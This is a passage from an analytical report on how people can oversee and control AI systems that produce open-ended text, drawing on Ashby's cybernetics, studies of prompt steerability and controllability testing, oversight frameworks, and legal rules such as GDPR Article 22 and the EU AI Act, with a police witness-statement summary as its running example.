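If outcomes do repeat within a column, contrary to the assumption, some of the disturbance disappears without any skill on *R*'s part. *The Law of Requisite Variety*, an entry in an online encyclopaedia of cybernetics, subtracts a further term, *K*, from the right-hand side to allow for this buffering. A tortoise's shell, for example, reduces all sorts of bites and blows to nearly the same harmless result while the tortoise does nothing.

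Ashby stresses that the law is a theorem about tables and doesn't depend on experiment. No new machine could refute it, but it doesn't apply to a situation whose table breaks the assumption. The law doesn't imply that a person must match the variety of everything a language model could write in order to control it.

### Acceptable outputs and the power to refuse

The 3,000 bits in a text matter only to somebody who wants that exact text, and hardly anybody does. The officer wants any summary that would serve the investigation. *Reframing AI Loss of Control* (Chin, Chiodo and colleagues, 2026) defines a person as in control if they can choose goals that are achievable but not already certain to happen, and can then reliably achieve them. A goal may be a single state of the world or a set of them, so by this definition an officer who reliably gets an acceptable summary has control, even if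 the model chose every word.

Ashby likewise counts the regulator as successful if it keeps every outcome within an acceptable set, which in the table above might be a and c. *R* can then win every time by playing left, right, left, right. In one of Ashby's exercises, a butler expects one of three guests. Mr A drinks only sherry or wine, Mrs B only gin or brandy, and Mr C only red wine, brandy or sherry. The cellar contains whisky, gin and sherry. The butler can satisfy any of them with just two drinks, gin and sherry, but must find out which guest has come before choosing between them.

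The number of bits a person must supply therefore depends on how often the model produces something acceptable by itself. If a fraction *q* of its drafts are acceptable, selecting an acceptable one takes about log₂(1/*q*) bits. That is one bit if half of them are acceptable and about ten if only one in a thousand is. For a given *q*, the number is the same whether the text has 50 words or 5,000.

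A veto can do even better than this suggests if the aim is only to keep bad drafts out. In Ashby's terms, the model's draft is *D*'s move, and the officer responds by approving or rejecting it. Each different draft produces a different file if approved, but every rejected draft produces the same empty file. The "reject" column therefore repeats one outcome, which breaks Ashby's assumption that no column does. As a result, the officer can block an unlimited variety of bad summaries with one bit per draft.

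For this to be enough, the officer has to recognise bad drafts, and an empty file has to be harmless.

Vetoes are attractive because recognising a bad draft is often easier than writing a good one. Chiodo and colleagues complain that none of the ten design patterns in a published set for human involvement lets the person abandon the task instead of correcting the output. Without that option, the person in effect has to be as good at the task as the machine. But a "reject" button doesn't help with errors the officer can't see, such as the missing push for somebody who hasn't read the statements.

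Even a fairly good reviewer can approve many bad outputs if the model produces mostly bad ones. For example, an officer might approve every acceptable draft summary, reject 90% of the unacceptable ones, and request a new draft after each rejection. If nine in ten drafts are acceptable, only about 1% of the summaries on file will be bad. If one in ten is acceptable, the same officer will approve ten good drafts and nine bad ones out of every 100, so 47% of the summaries on file will be bad.

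Whether stopping is harmless depends on the task. An empty file does little damage if the officer can write the summary by hand that afternoon, but more if a colleague needs it for an interview in ten minutes. There also isn't always time to stop. In 2018 a self-driving Uber test car killed a pedestrian. Chiodo and colleagues class the set-up as trivial monitoring, although the safety driver could also steer. The system detected the pedestrian 5.6 seconds before impact but first warned the driver 0.2 seconds before. The driver, who had been looking down, took the wheel with 0.02 seconds left.

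A veto also can't create an acceptable output, so anyone who needs one from a model that rarely produces them has to be able to steer the model.

### Steering with prompts

Ashby shows how a person could determine an output with very few bits. If a regulator can hold the outcome at any chosen target despite disturbances, whoever sets the target has complete control over the outcome. For example, a person setting a thermostat can control a room's temperature without knowing anything about draughts. A language model that reliably met its user's requests would give the user the same kind of control. Several experiments have tested how close models come to this.

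Bhargava, Looi and colleagues (2023), in *What's the Magic Word?*, made an early attempt to apply control theory to prompts. They call an output reachable from a given starting text if some prompt makes the model produce it. A model is *k*-ε controllable on a set of examples if prompts of at most *k* tokens (words or fragments of words) can produce the desired output in at least a fraction 1 − ε of them. They used search algorithms to look for prompts of up to ten tokens that, when placed before a short Wikipedia passage, would make the model continue the passage with a chosen token.

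The algorithms could make the models produce the token that came next in Wikipedia at least 97% of the time. They could produce any given one of the 75 most likely next tokens at least 85% of the time. For tokens drawn from the full range of likelihood, the figure was 46% for Falcon-7b, one of the three models tested. These are lower bounds, because the search may have missed prompts that would have worked. Sometimes a prompt of four tokens or fewer made one of the least likely next tokens the most likely.

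The results show that prompts can strongly control a model's output, but not that people can exercise that control. An algorithm found the prompts by trial and error, and the target output was a single token. Bhargava and colleagues left longer outputs to future work.

Vafa, Bentley and colleagues (2025), in *What's Producible May Not Be Reachable*, tested people instead. They divide the shortfall in a user's result into two parts. The producibility gap is the difference between the best possible output and the best one the model can produce. The steerability gap is the difference between the best one the model can produce and the one the user gets. To isolate the steerability gap, they had a model generate an image, which established that it could produce the target. They then showed the image to a participant, who had five attempts to make the same model reproduce it.

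Across ten image models and 554 target images, other people rated participants' attempts to match the target unsatisfactory 60% of the time. The fifth attempt was closer to the target than the first in only 62% of cases, compared with 50% expected by chance. Participants' best attempts were better than their first, but much of that improvement may have been luck. A language model that rewrote the first prompt without access to the target or any results achieved 52% of the improvement that people did with the same number of attempts.

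Text was no easier to control in a smaller study, where participants tried to make five language models rewrite a news headline to match a target version. Their prompts could not include words that appeared only in the target. Raters were very satisfied with the result 17% of the time, and the last attempt was not reliably better than the first.

Matching a particular target is a harsh test for someone who would be happy with any acceptable output. The models are also old, and newer ones may well follow instructions better. But the lack of improvement over five attempts counts against the idea that more rounds of interaction give a person more control. Participants saw the result of each prompt and could respond to it, which is roughly what Chiodo and colleagues recommend.

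Vafa and colleagues also tested a different interface, in which participants wrote one prompt and then, in each later round, either kept the current image or chose one of two suggested variations. Each choice carries at most 1.6 bits, far less than a rewritten prompt can. Yet after the researchers trained the system to suggest useful variations, the average improvement was more than twice as large as with rewritten prompts. The number of bits a person can send is only an upper limit on their control, and most of the bits in a prompt may add nothing to that control.

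### Testing whether a model is controllable

*GenCtrl* (Cheng, Amo Alonso and colleagues, 2026) offers a test of controllability for any generative model. The tester chooses a set of starting texts, a set of prompts, and a measurement that turns each output into a number or category, such as its length or formality. The reachable set from one starting text contains every measured value that some sequence of prompts can produce in a given number of turns. The model is controllable on a set of values if those values are reachable from every starting text.

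Since nobody can try every prompt, Cheng and colleagues relax the definitions. They group continuous values into bins, ignore any bin whose probability is below a threshold *p*, and allow a fraction α of starting texts to fail. In their illustration, a model gets one of four openings, such as "Hi" or "Hello", and a request for a sentence of a certain length. If lengths of 2, 3, 5 and 8 are each reachable from three of the four openings, those lengths make up the controllable set for α = 25%.

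They then prove how many random trials are enough. With *N* bins, the tester will see every bin of probability at least *p*, with confidence 1 − δ, after

*m* ≥ max(*N*, log(δ/*N*) / log(1 − *p*))

trials from one starting text. For ten bins, a threshold of 5% and 95% confidence, that comes to 104 trials. The proof assumes nothing about how the model works inside, so it also applies to models that only their owners can inspect.

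In the main text experiment, Cheng and colleagues asked three small language models for stories with a target formality between 0 and 1, scored by another neural network. After each attempt, the user reported the score and whether the story was too formal or too informal. Without worked examples in the first prompt, no model was fully controllable within five turns. With five examples, Qwen3-4B and Gemma3-4B were fully controllable, but SmolLM3-3B was not. Even with feedback this explicit on each story, the models often overshot the target instead of settling on it.

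Controllability in this sense requires only that each value has some prompt that produces it, so a model that wrote formal stories when asked for informal ones, and vice versa, could pass. Cheng and colleagues therefore separately measure calibration, meaning how closely the output matches the request. Qwen3-4B did well when given examples, with a median error of 0.09. Without examples, larger Qwen models covered more of the range, but even the 14-billion-parameter version missed the requested formality by about 0.25 on average, compared with 0.33 for picking formalities at random.

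Results varied greatly between tasks. Gemma3-4B was almost perfectly calibrated when asked for an odd or even number, or for a string of a given length. Image models did worse. When asked for between 0 and 20 objects on a white background, the best model had a median error of about 3.5 objects, and the models were even worse at putting an object in a requested position. Control generally improved with model size, and the leading models of late 2026 are far larger than any language model in these tests, so the error rates are probably out of date. The guarantees also hold only for the chosen prompts, starting texts and measurement, so a model that fails the test might still respond to better prompts.

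The number of trials grows with the number of bins, so Cheng and colleagues suggest using just two, safe and unsafe, when the full range of outputs is too complex. This two-way split fits the idea of an acceptable set. If 72 random trials produce no unsafe output, the tester can be 95% confident that less than 5% of all outputs for that starting text and those prompts are unsafe. Lowering that limit to 0.1% takes about 3,700 trials.

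But the test requires a way to sort the outputs into the two bins. A program can count the words in a summary of the pub fight, and a neural network can estimate how formal it is. Neither measurement shows whether the summary gives the push the prominence it deserves. To test that, someone would have to read 72 summaries alongside the six statements and decide each time what counts as acceptable.

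## Oversight, control and what an overseer must be able to do

Oversight means watching and assessing a system, with the authority to have it corrected. Somebody who reads 72 summaries alongside the witness statements to find out whether a model is safe to use is overseeing the model. A person can oversee a system without much control over its outcomes, as when an inspector finds every fault but waits months for somebody else to fix them. A person can also have control without much oversight. For example, a user may get exactly the text they want from a model without asking whether it is any good.

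### Preventing failures and finding them

Manheim and Homewood (2025), in *Limits of Safe AI Deployment*, distinguish control from oversight mainly by timing. Control consists of technical and management measures that act before or during operation. Oversight either comes after the event or belongs to policy and governance. Control is meant to prevent failures, while oversight is meant to detect them, repair the damage or create "incentives for future prevention". On this view, a developer's standing instructions to a chatbot and the chatbot's training on human feedback are both forms of control, because they shape the output before anybody sees it, while an audit of last month's conversations is oversight.

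Timing alone doesn't separate oversight from control. Manheim and Homewood also count red-teaming, in which testers attack a system before its release to find weaknesses, as oversight. They include watching a system in real time and stepping in when something goes wrong as well. They reconcile this with their definitions by saying that oversight can prevent a failure only through a control. For example, a person who notices a fault while watching a system is overseeing it, and the stop button they use is the control.

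The same person can also be either an overseer or part of the control, depending on how the system is defined. In one of Manheim and Homewood's examples, a worker inspects the products of an automated factory line and rejects the bad ones. If the system is only the line, the inspector oversees it from outside. If the system includes the inspector, it has a human in the loop and the inspection is part of its control. The same applies to a police officer who checks a model's summaries. Manheim and Homewood leave the definition to whoever documents the system, which is reasonable because it doesn't change which errors the officer can catch.

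Manheim and Homewood are stricter about when supervision can work. Control needs either limits defined in advance or a person who can judge on the spot what to allow. If "context changes or the scope of action is not constrained", they write, designing controls to limit failures "will be impossible", at least until researchers can build reliable models of the world in which such systems act. Real-time oversight needs a person who understands the system and can step in before the harm occurs. A car's fuel injection is too fast for that, but engineers can specify its limits and let it run unsupervised. When a language model changes code in a complex system, even the system's own developers often don't understand what a change will do. Tests or formal proofs may catch the errors, but Manheim and Homewood do not regard watching the changes as meaningful oversight. Oversight after the event requires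 that somebody can detect the failure and undo it or limit the damage, as a bank does when it reverses a fraudulent payment.

An overseer has time to read generated prose but can write down few limits on what it should say. Some control is still possible because what a system can do can be restricted separately from what it writes. For example, a police force can prevent its summarising software from sending emails or altering the original statements, even though it can't specify the right summary.

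### Taking away one condition at a time

Sterz, Hermanns and colleagues (2024), in *On the Quest for Effectiveness in Human Oversight*, ask what a person needs in order to oversee a system well. They take the main purpose of oversight to be reducing risk, and argue that an overseer is effective if and only if they have all of the following:

- causal power, meaning that they can make a relevant difference to the system or its effects;
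- epistemic access, meaning that they know enough about their situation to tell when to act and how;
- self-control, meaning that they can decide on any course of action open to them and carry it out;
- fitting intentions, meaning that they want to reduce the risks, with due regard for other people's interests.

Someone who meets the first three conditions is morally responsible, so an effective overseer is a morally responsible person with the right intentions. Effectiveness comes in degrees, and Sterz and colleagues call an overseer effective if they are effective enough for the context. Competence isn't a separate condition because it matters only by making an overseer more likely to meet the others.

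The loan officer lacks causal power if the bank's software rejects low-scoring applicants by itself and the officer can only type an objection into a box that nobody reads. Even if the officer sees that somebody mistyped an applicant's age, the applicant still gets no loan. Sterz and colleagues call this a pseudo-option, like a stop button that doesn't work. The police officer has a pseudo-option if colleagues always receive the model's original draft instead of the corrected one. In both cases, the solution is to make the officer's correction take effect. Generated text is if anything easier to correct than a score, because the police officer can rewrite a misleading sentence on the spot, whereas the loan officer can overrule a score but can't fix it.

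A manager who threatens to sack anybody who overrides the software takes away the loan officer's self-control. *Secure human oversight of AI* (2025) classifies threats this way because they let somebody else control the overseer's actions. Exhaustion has a similar effect, as does work dull enough to make a normal person's mind wander. The police officer is equally vulnerable to threats but more vulnerable to exhaustion, because checking a page against its sources takes several minutes, while the loan officer can look at a score in a few seconds.

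If the loan officer earns a commission on every loan, their intentions may no longer fit the role. A police officer who is already convinced that the man in the red jacket is guilty may be glad that the summary omits the push. Open-ended output probably makes bad intentions harder to expose. When a loan officer keeps rejecting applicants with good scores, an auditor can compare the decisions with the scores, but a police officer who changes "distressed" to "aggressive" can defend it as a choice of words. *Design Considerations for Human Oversight of AI* (2025) concedes that designers may be unable to stop ill-intentioned overseers, but suggests that more satisfying work could make good intentions more likely.

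### Why open-ended output mainly threatens knowledge

A loan officer who sees only the score, without the applicant's file, can no longer catch the mistyped age. The score is still useful because the bank has measured how often applicants with that score default. A police officer who has the summary but not the six statements has no comparable figure. The officer can see that the summary is well written, but that is poor evidence of its accuracy, since language models write misleading summaries just as fluently as accurate ones.

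Returning the documents helps the loan officer, who can check the applicant's age at a glance, more than the police officer, who has to read all six statements and work out what a summary should contain. Relins and Birks point out that a reviewer can find an error in this kind of analysis only by already knowing the correct analysis or deriving it independently.

Even after reading everything, the police officer may still lack some of what Sterz and colleagues think an overseer needs to know, including the state of the system, the risks, the available interventions, their effects, and which effects are most desirable. The bank settled much of that last question for the loan officer when it chose what the score should predict. Nobody has settled how prominent the push should be, so there may be no fact for the police officer to look up.

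For the same reason, the usual aids to epistemic access do less for generated text. *Human Oversight of Automated Decision-Making* (2025), a briefing from the European Data Protection Supervisor (EDPS), recommends that systems give operators confidence scores and a clear rationale. A 95% chance that an applicant will repay has a definite meaning, but a 95% chance that a summary is acceptable has one only if somebody has first decided what makes a summary acceptable. A rationale that links each sentence of the summary to a statement would help the officer check the sentences that are there, but would not help the officer notice the sentence the model left out.

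Sterz and colleagues require "sufficient" rather than perfect knowledge, and they leave the word vague on purpose because different jobs need different amounts. As a result, a police force can't use the definition to decide how many of the six statements an officer must read. It is easy to say that the officer knew too little after a bad summary has caused trouble, but a force would want to know that beforehand.

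### When the user is also the overseer

Baum and Laux define a human overseer as someone who is systematically prepared to monitor a process consciously, and is in a position to do so and to intervene if necessary, to reduce the risks from AI substantially. They treat oversight as a normative role that combines a position on the loop with standards of preparation and capacity. An officer who must approve every summary, and does so without reading it, is therefore in the loop but not an overseer. They admit that it is hard to say how much risk reduction is enough when there is no ground truth for "safe enough".

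Under this definition, a careful officer is both a part of the process, which needs the officer's approval, and an overseer who looks for faults in it from outside. Separating the two roles draws attention to whether the officer has been given the time, training and authority to find faults, which nobody can tell from a signature. The separation still seems artificial when both roles consist of reading the same page.

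The two roles can also conflict. Sterz and colleagues describe a personnel manager who has to invite only the best candidates to interview while also preventing the software that ranks them from treating them unfairly. If the only way to correct an unfair ranking is to invite people who look weaker on paper, the manager can't fully satisfy both demands. The police officer's conflict is more ordinary, since someone who used a language model to save an afternoon's work has a reason to hope that its summary is good enough.

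With generative AI, the user may also have introduced the error. If the officer asks for a summary of "the assault by the man in the red jacket", the model may well leave out the push because the officer has already described the man as the attacker. The officer is then the person least likely to notice the omission, since the summary matches what they already thought.

American police departments already use language models to draft reports from body camera audio. Ferguson (2025) notes in *Generative Suspicion and the Risks of AI-Assisted Police Reports* that a police report is often the only official record of an incident, and that it influences pretrial detention, plea bargains and trial strategy. The officer who reviews the draft was usually at the scene, so is better able to check it than someone who has only witness statements. But the officer also has a personal interest in how the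 report describes their conduct. The ACLU, an American civil liberties organisation, opposes the practice partly because it considers both the models and the people meant to oversee them unreliable.

Baum and Laux suggest two ways to reduce the problem when nobody else is available to do the front-line checking. An independent person can review the system at another level of the organisation, or the software can be designed to reveal disagreements between the user's judgement and an independent benchmark. Sterz and colleagues mention a related technique, in which overseers make up their own minds before they see the system's output. A loan officer can do this in a minute by estimating the risk and then comparing the estimate with the score. A police officer would first have to note the main points of all six statements, which is much of the work of writing the summary. It might take less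 work to have a second model write its own summary and highlight any fact that appears in only one of the two. That would expose the missing push if the second summary included it, but similar models may well leave out the same things.

### Checking one summary or thousands

Gaube, Langer and colleagues (2026) develop the suggestion of a second level of review in more detail in *Keeping an Eye on AI*, a framework that grew out of a 2025 seminar in Germany. They divide oversight into at least three layers. In real-time oversight, somebody monitors individual outputs and can halt, change or override them before they do harm, as when a radiologist corrects an AI-generated report on a patient. In systemic oversight, somebody looks for patterns across many cases and changes the model, the task or the organisation to prevent future harm. For example, a developer might notice that the radiology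 system is getting worse and retrain it. Compliance oversight enforces legal and contractual duties.

Overseers in every layer go through the same cycle of monitoring, assessing the risk, deciding and intervening. They can also pass problems to one another. For example, a radiologist who keeps finding the same error can report it to the developers. The layers describe roles, and one person can hold several. Gaube and colleagues turned the framework into a template for documenting who does what, and tried it on hiring, air traffic control, insulin delivery and medical diagnosis. In the hiring case, it exposed a risk that responsibility would rest with neither of two designated overseers. Kevin Baum co-wrote this framework, the taxonomy with Laux, the four conditions and the study of statistics tutors, so the agreement among these papers is not independent confirmation.

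Systemic oversight of a credit score is straightforward in principle, because the bank can compare its predictions with actual defaults. A police force with 10,000 summaries has no comparable outcome to count. It could ask people to rate a sample, or have another language model rate them all, but both methods require a standard for judging the summaries, and that standard is missing.

Automated ratings can be unstable. *Reference-Free Rating of LLM Responses via Latent Information* (2025) had language models rate each response ten times, without a reference answer for comparison. At least one rating in five differed from the model's most frequent rating of that response. The ratings also clustered at the high end of the scale, because most responses look good in isolation. Newer models may be more consistent, but consistency wouldn't show that they were applying the right standard.

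*Validating LLM-as-a-Judge Systems in the Absence of Gold Labels* (Guerdan, Barocas and colleagues, 2025) examines the standard used to evaluate automated judges. Evaluators usually collect several human ratings of each output, combine them into one "gold label", and prefer the automated judge that agrees with those labels most often. This assumes each output has a single correct rating. The paper distinguishes three reasons why human ratings differ: people interpret the task differently, they make mistakes, and the form forces them to pick one answer when they think more than one is reasonable.

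Forcing raters to choose a single answer can greatly change the measured failure rate. Suppose experienced officers examine 100 summaries and agree that 50 are acceptable, 10 are unacceptable, and 40 could reasonably go either way. If the form allows only "acceptable" or "unacceptable", the software's failure rate is 10% when the officers give doubtful cases the benefit of the doubt and 50% when they are cautious, even though their opinions of the summaries are the same. Guerdan and colleagues would let raters select every answer they consider reasonable, which would keep the 40 disputed cases visible. In their experiment, five commercial language models rated the toxicity of online comments. The usual method selected a model that performed 34% worse than the one they selected after allowing for multiple reasonable ratings. Somebody still has to decide how many objections make a comment toxic,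 which Guerdan and colleagues describe as a policy decision.

Aggregate oversight can still find some faults that nobody could establish from a single output. One summary that calls a man "aggressive" proves very little. If the software uses the word twice as often for one ethnic group, the model may be at fault, or the underlying incidents may differ. A police force could find out by running the same statements through the software twice with only the names changed. This test only requires agreement that a person's name shouldn't affect the choice of adjective, not an agreed score for a good summary. Other partial standards, such as getting the number of witnesses right, can also be checked without such a score.

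Systemic oversight can't protect the man whose summary went on the file yesterday. Manheim and Homewood suggest a rough measure of supervision that multiplies coverage, detection and remediation. If a force audits 10% of its summaries, and the auditors notice half of the bad ones they read and correct 80% of those in time, the audit fixes 4% of all the bad summaries. The audit may still be worth doing if it leads to a better model, but it is a poor substitute for having somebody read the summary before a colleague relies on it.

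### Eight tutors without a common standard

Faas and colleagues studied this kind of work in practice by following statistics tutors for three months. The tutors could skip most of the 2,493 interactions between students and the learning assistant. A researcher sat in on twelve weekly meetings, and the tutors completed four questionnaires and took part in workshops after six and twelve weeks.

In the first workshop, the tutors described the work as repetitive, and most didn't know whether their feedback had any effect. In week 9, the researchers introduced six changes. Tutors could now filter conversations, save them, share them with one another, send messages to students and receive comments on their own feedback. The researchers also used the tutors' earlier feedback to revise the assistant's instructions, mainly to make its explanations shorter and its hints less revealing.

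The tutors liked the filter and the sharing best. Their ratings of how well they had mastered the task rose in all but one case, where they stayed the same, but the tutors still had doubts about their impact. The study was small, had no comparison group, and covered about three weeks of using the new interface. It examined the tutors' experience of the work, so it doesn't show whether they got better at finding errors.

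The more important finding for open-ended output is that the tutors lacked a common standard. Their feedback was inconsistent, and some of them noticed. One realised that what looked like a problem in one chat looked like the opposite in another. They asked for common guidance so that the results would be fair. Faas and colleagues conclude that the tutors had found a normative gap, which more information about the assistant wouldn't fill. An interface can show tutors where they disagree and give them a place to discuss it, but someone responsible for the course has to decide how the assistant should behave, or each tutor will decide separately for the chats they open.

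### Judging and intervening

Gaube and colleagues connect monitoring mainly with epistemic access and intervention mainly with causal power. An overseer can have either without the other, although a phrase like "human review" suggests both.

The tutors could judge, but for most of the term they could hardly intervene. A similar limit had more serious consequences in 2020, when the English exams regulator Ofqual used an algorithm to standardise school grades and about 40% of students got lower grades than their teachers had predicted. Ofqual had set up an external advisory group, but according to the EDPS, the group had no power to alter how the algorithm was applied. Overseers who do have the power to intervene may still hold back. Sterz and colleagues suggest that someone who must file a report after every override may let a bad output through if they expect trouble explaining why it was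 bad.

Intervening without judging is less familiar but easy. Sterz and colleagues mention people in badly designed jobs who override a system's outputs to feel needed. An officer who rejects every summary longer than a page is intervening too, without forming any view of the fight. People with the authority to intervene can also exercise very little independent judgement. In 2017, police in Durham, in the north of England, began using a system that classified suspects as having a low, moderate or high risk of reoffending. Officers kept the final decision, but the EDPS says they frequently followed the recommendation. That alone doesn't prove they had stopped thinking, since an officer who carefully considers a good recommendation will also follow it.

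The number of interventions is therefore a poor measure of the quality of oversight. Suppose ten summaries in every hundred are bad. One officer rejects those ten, while another rejects ten at random and catches, on average, one. Both have a rejection rate of 10%. *From Language Models to World-Acting Systems* recommends measuring detection, the quality of intervention, time, mental effort and eventual recovery, instead of checking that an approval button exists. A police force could plant errors in some of its drafts and record how many an officer notices and how many the officer corrects. This would work well for a wrong name or an invented seventh witness, but less well for the missing push, because two experienced officers might disagree about whether leaving it out was an error.

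## Legal tests of human involvement

Legal rules on human involvement mostly concern the conditions of the reviewer's job, such as whether the reviewer has the training, information and authority to change an outcome. They seldom measure how many errors the reviewer catches.

Human involvement also has two nearly opposite functions in the law. In data protection law, it can release an organisation from rules that would otherwise apply to a decision, which gives the organisation a reason to exaggerate how much its reviewers do. The European Union's AI Act and the Pentagon's directive on autonomous weapons require the organisations they cover to provide for human involvement, so those organisations have a reason to provide as little review as the rules allow.

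### Keeping a decision outside the rules

Article 22 of the EU's General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR) gives people the right not to be subject to a decision "based solely on automated processing" if it has legal or similarly significant effects on them. The right does not apply if a contract requires the decision, a law authorises it, or the person has explicitly consented to it. Even when an organisation relies on a contract or consent, the person can demand human intervention, give their side and contest the decision.

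Article 22 doesn't specify how much a human has to do before a decision stops being "solely" automated. Guidelines from the EU's data protection authorities, revised in 2018, partly clarify this. They require more than a token gesture, and somebody with the authority and competence to change the decision has to consider all the relevant data.

In *OQ v Land Hessen* (2023), the EU's highest court, the CJEU, made it harder for a bank to avoid Article 22 by having a loan officer sign every refusal. Lawyers usually call the case SCHUFA, after a German company that sells lenders a score for each consumer's probability of repaying. A lender refused a loan to a woman, OQ, after receiving negative information from SCHUFA. When she asked to see her data, SCHUFA gave her the score and a broad outline of its methods, but withheld the factors and their weights as trade secrets. It added that its customers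 made the decisions.

The court identified three conditions for Article 22 to apply: there must be a decision, it must rest solely on automated processing, and it must have legal or similarly significant effects. In the court's view, the score itself could meet all three. The word "decision" was broad enough to cover a calculation of creditworthiness, and nobody disputed that SCHUFA had automated the calculation. The German court that referred the case had found that a low score led banks to refuse a loan "in almost all cases". Because the score played a "determining role", SCHUFA had already made an automated decision about OQ when it calculated it.

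The court also wanted to prevent a gap in protection. If the score were treated as preparatory, SCHUFA would have no duty to explain to OQ how it calculated the score. The bank might have that duty but generally wouldn't have the information.

A loan officer can therefore be in the loop in the strict sense while the law treats the decision as automated. As Verfassungsblog (2023) observed, this result depends on a factual finding about how lenders used the scores. That finding doesn't distinguish a loan officer who studies every file and nearly always ends up agreeing with a good score from one who never opens a file, because both refuse almost everybody with a low score.

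Britain rewrote its version of Article 22 in the *Data (Use and Access) Act 2025*, whose provisions on automated decisions came fully into force in February 2026. Under the Act, a decision is solely automated if there is "no meaningful human involvement" in taking it. The EU court reads Article 22 as a ban with exceptions, whereas the British Act allows most automated decisions as long as the organisation informs the person, hears their objections, provides human intervention on request and lets them contest the result. Stricter limits remain for sensitive data, such as health records.

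The Act doesn't define "meaningful". It requires anyone applying the test to consider how far the decision relied on profiling, meaning automated evaluation of a person's characteristics or behaviour, and it lets a minister specify which arrangements count. The Information Commissioner's Office (ICO), the British regulator, published draft guidance in March 2026. According to the law firm Burges Salmon, the draft requires a reviewer to:

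- look at the decision while it can still be changed;
- be able to alter the outcome;
- have enough training to understand the system's logic, limitations and risks;
- take into account the relevant data and factors.

Many organisations probably fail this test without knowing it. The ICO spoke to 30 employers about automated recruitment between March 2025 and January 2026 and concluded that many were "likely relying on solely automated decisions" (quoted in Chambers).

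The same Act has a much weaker test for the intelligence services. Their decisions count as entirely automated only if no human has an opportunity to "accept, reject or influence" them, so a decision passes the test even if the person who could have overridden it never looked at it. The police have to meet the "meaningful" standard, but they can leave a suspect uninformed if, for example, telling them would prejudice an investigation. If they do this, they have to reconsider the decision as soon as they reasonably can, with meaningful human involvement, as a substitute for the suspect's own chance to object.

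In 2025, California's privacy regulator completed regulations on technology that replaces or substantially replaces human decision-making about matters such as lending, housing, jobs and healthcare. Businesses must comply by January 2027. Under the regulations' definition of this technology, a system falls outside the rules only if a human knows how to interpret and use its output, analyses the output together with any other relevant information, and has the authority to change the decision.

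An earlier draft of California's rules also covered technology whose output was a key factor in a human's decision, which might have included a generated summary. The regulator dropped that part in 2025, after businesses objected that the definition was too broad.

### Providing for human oversight

The AI Act, by contrast, lists high-risk uses in eight areas, including credit, employment, policing and the courts, and sets requirements for systems intended for those uses. The European Commission's *Draft Commission guidelines on the classification of high-risk AI systems* (2026) explain that human involvement can't change a system's purpose, so a provider can't take a system off the list "simply by adding" a requirement for human involvement.

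Article 14 of the Act covers human oversight. The text, which appears on the European Commission's *Article 14* page, requires providers to design high-risk systems so that people can effectively oversee them while they are in use. As far as is appropriate and proportionate, an overseer must be able to:

- understand what the system can and can't do, and notice when it behaves unexpectedly;
- remain aware of automation bias, the tendency to accept a machine's suggestion even when there is evidence that it is wrong;
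- interpret the output correctly;
- decide not to use the system, or disregard, override or reverse its output;
- interrupt the system with a stop button or something similar.

Another article requires the organisation using the system to choose overseers with the necessary competence, training and authority.

The Act's high-risk rules do not apply yet. They were due to start in August 2026, but the European Parliament and Council's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026) postponed them after delays to the technical standards and to the national bodies that will enforce the Act. The rules will now apply from 2 December 2027 for the uses on the list and from 2 August 2028 for AI built into regulated products, according to *Digital Omnibus on AI has been published*, a summary by the law firm Cuatrecasas.

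Some of Article 14 suits generated text well, since an overseer can easily disregard or override a summary. Other parts assume a known standard for judging whether the output is correct. A loan officer needs training to interpret a score of 640 correctly, but a police officer can interpret every sentence of a summary correctly and find no "anomaly" in it, even if it omits the push.

Article 14 requires independent judgement only when a system identifies somebody from a distance by their face or another biometric feature. Two competent people must then separately confirm the match before anybody acts on it. Lawmakers can waive this requirement for policing and border control if they consider it disproportionate. The double check makes sense for biometric matches because a match is either right or wrong, but two people who separately check a summary may disagree without either being wrong.

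The US Defense Department's Directive 3000.09 is the vaguest of these rules. It requires weapon designs that let commanders and operators exercise "appropriate levels of human judgment over the use of force". Trained operators must also be able to understand the interface, see the system's status, and activate and deactivate its functions. The judgment doesn't have to concern each target, so a commander might exercise it hours beforehand, when deciding where and against what kind of target to use a weapon.

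| | GDPR Article 22 | UK Act | California | AI Act Article 14 | Directive 3000.09 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Applies to | Significant decisions about people | Significant decisions about people | Significant decisions by businesses | Listed high-risk uses | Autonomous and semi-autonomous weapons |
| Competence | Required by guidelines | Training, in draft guidance | Can interpret and use the output | Understands capacities and limitations | Trained operators |
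| Information | All relevant data, in guidelines | Relevant data and factors, in draft guidance | Output and other relevant information | Means of interpreting the output | Clear interface and system status |
| Authority | To change the decision, in guidelines | To alter the outcome, in draft guidance | To make or change the decision | To override the output or stop the system | To judge the use of force and deactivate functions |
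| Timing | Not stated | Before the decision takes effect, in draft guidance | Not stated | While the system is in use | Not stated |
| Independence | Heavy reliance on a score may count against it | Extent of profiling counts | Must analyse more than the output | Two separate checks, for biometric matches only | Not stated |

Authority is the requirement that appears most consistently and independence the one that appears least, which is a problem for generated text. The police supervisor who knows the pub fight only from the summary could have training, time and full authority, and still be unable to notice that the push is missing. California comes closest to addressing this, because a reviewer who must analyse "other relevant information" would have to open the witness statements. But its rules apply to businesses, so they wouldn't cover the police.

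### When a summary decides

No rule in the table excludes output just because it is open-ended. If a model writes and sends letters rejecting job applicants, each letter is generated text that also communicates a significant decision. A system that drafts court judgments is high-risk under the Commission's draft guidelines, even though a judgment isn't fully specified in advance. Generated text is most likely to fall outside these rules when a person reads it before deciding something else.

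Of this report's two main examples, the AI Act lists credit scoring of individuals as high-risk but not police summaries. The list also includes systems that the police use to evaluate the reliability of evidence. The European Commission gives the example of a tool that checks witnesses' statements for internal consistency. It excludes from this category tools that only collect, arrange, translate or transcribe information, or reconstruct a timeline.

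A summary of six witness statements could fit either description. If the model leaves out the push because only two witnesses mentioned it, the effect is much the same as treating those two as unreliable. But the Act classifies systems by their intended purpose, and the provider can truthfully say that the software is for summarising. Article 14 would therefore probably not apply unless the provider also advertised the software as a way to weigh the witnesses against one another.

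The same text might be treated more strictly in a courtroom. The draft guidelines place software that transcribes hearings outside the high-risk category, but warn that this could change if AI then summarises the transcript or selects the key arguments for a judge. That distinction seems sensible, but it is less obvious why selecting key points for a judge should be riskier than selecting them for a police supervisor, whose decision may determine whether the case reaches a judge at all.

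The Act also exempts "preparatory" tasks within the listed uses, such as indexing documents or finding the relevant legal provisions. The European Commission reads this exemption narrowly. Software can give general information to the person deciding, but not a specific recommendation or evaluation of the case. The summarising software is not on the list, so it doesn't need an exemption. If it were listed, the exemption might not help, because a summary of one particular fight is hardly general information.

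A provider gains little by splitting a system into harmless-looking parts. If one component summarises the statements and another uses the summary to estimate whether the suspect will reoffend, the draft guidelines call for assessing the whole configuration together. The same applies to agents that carry out linked actions.

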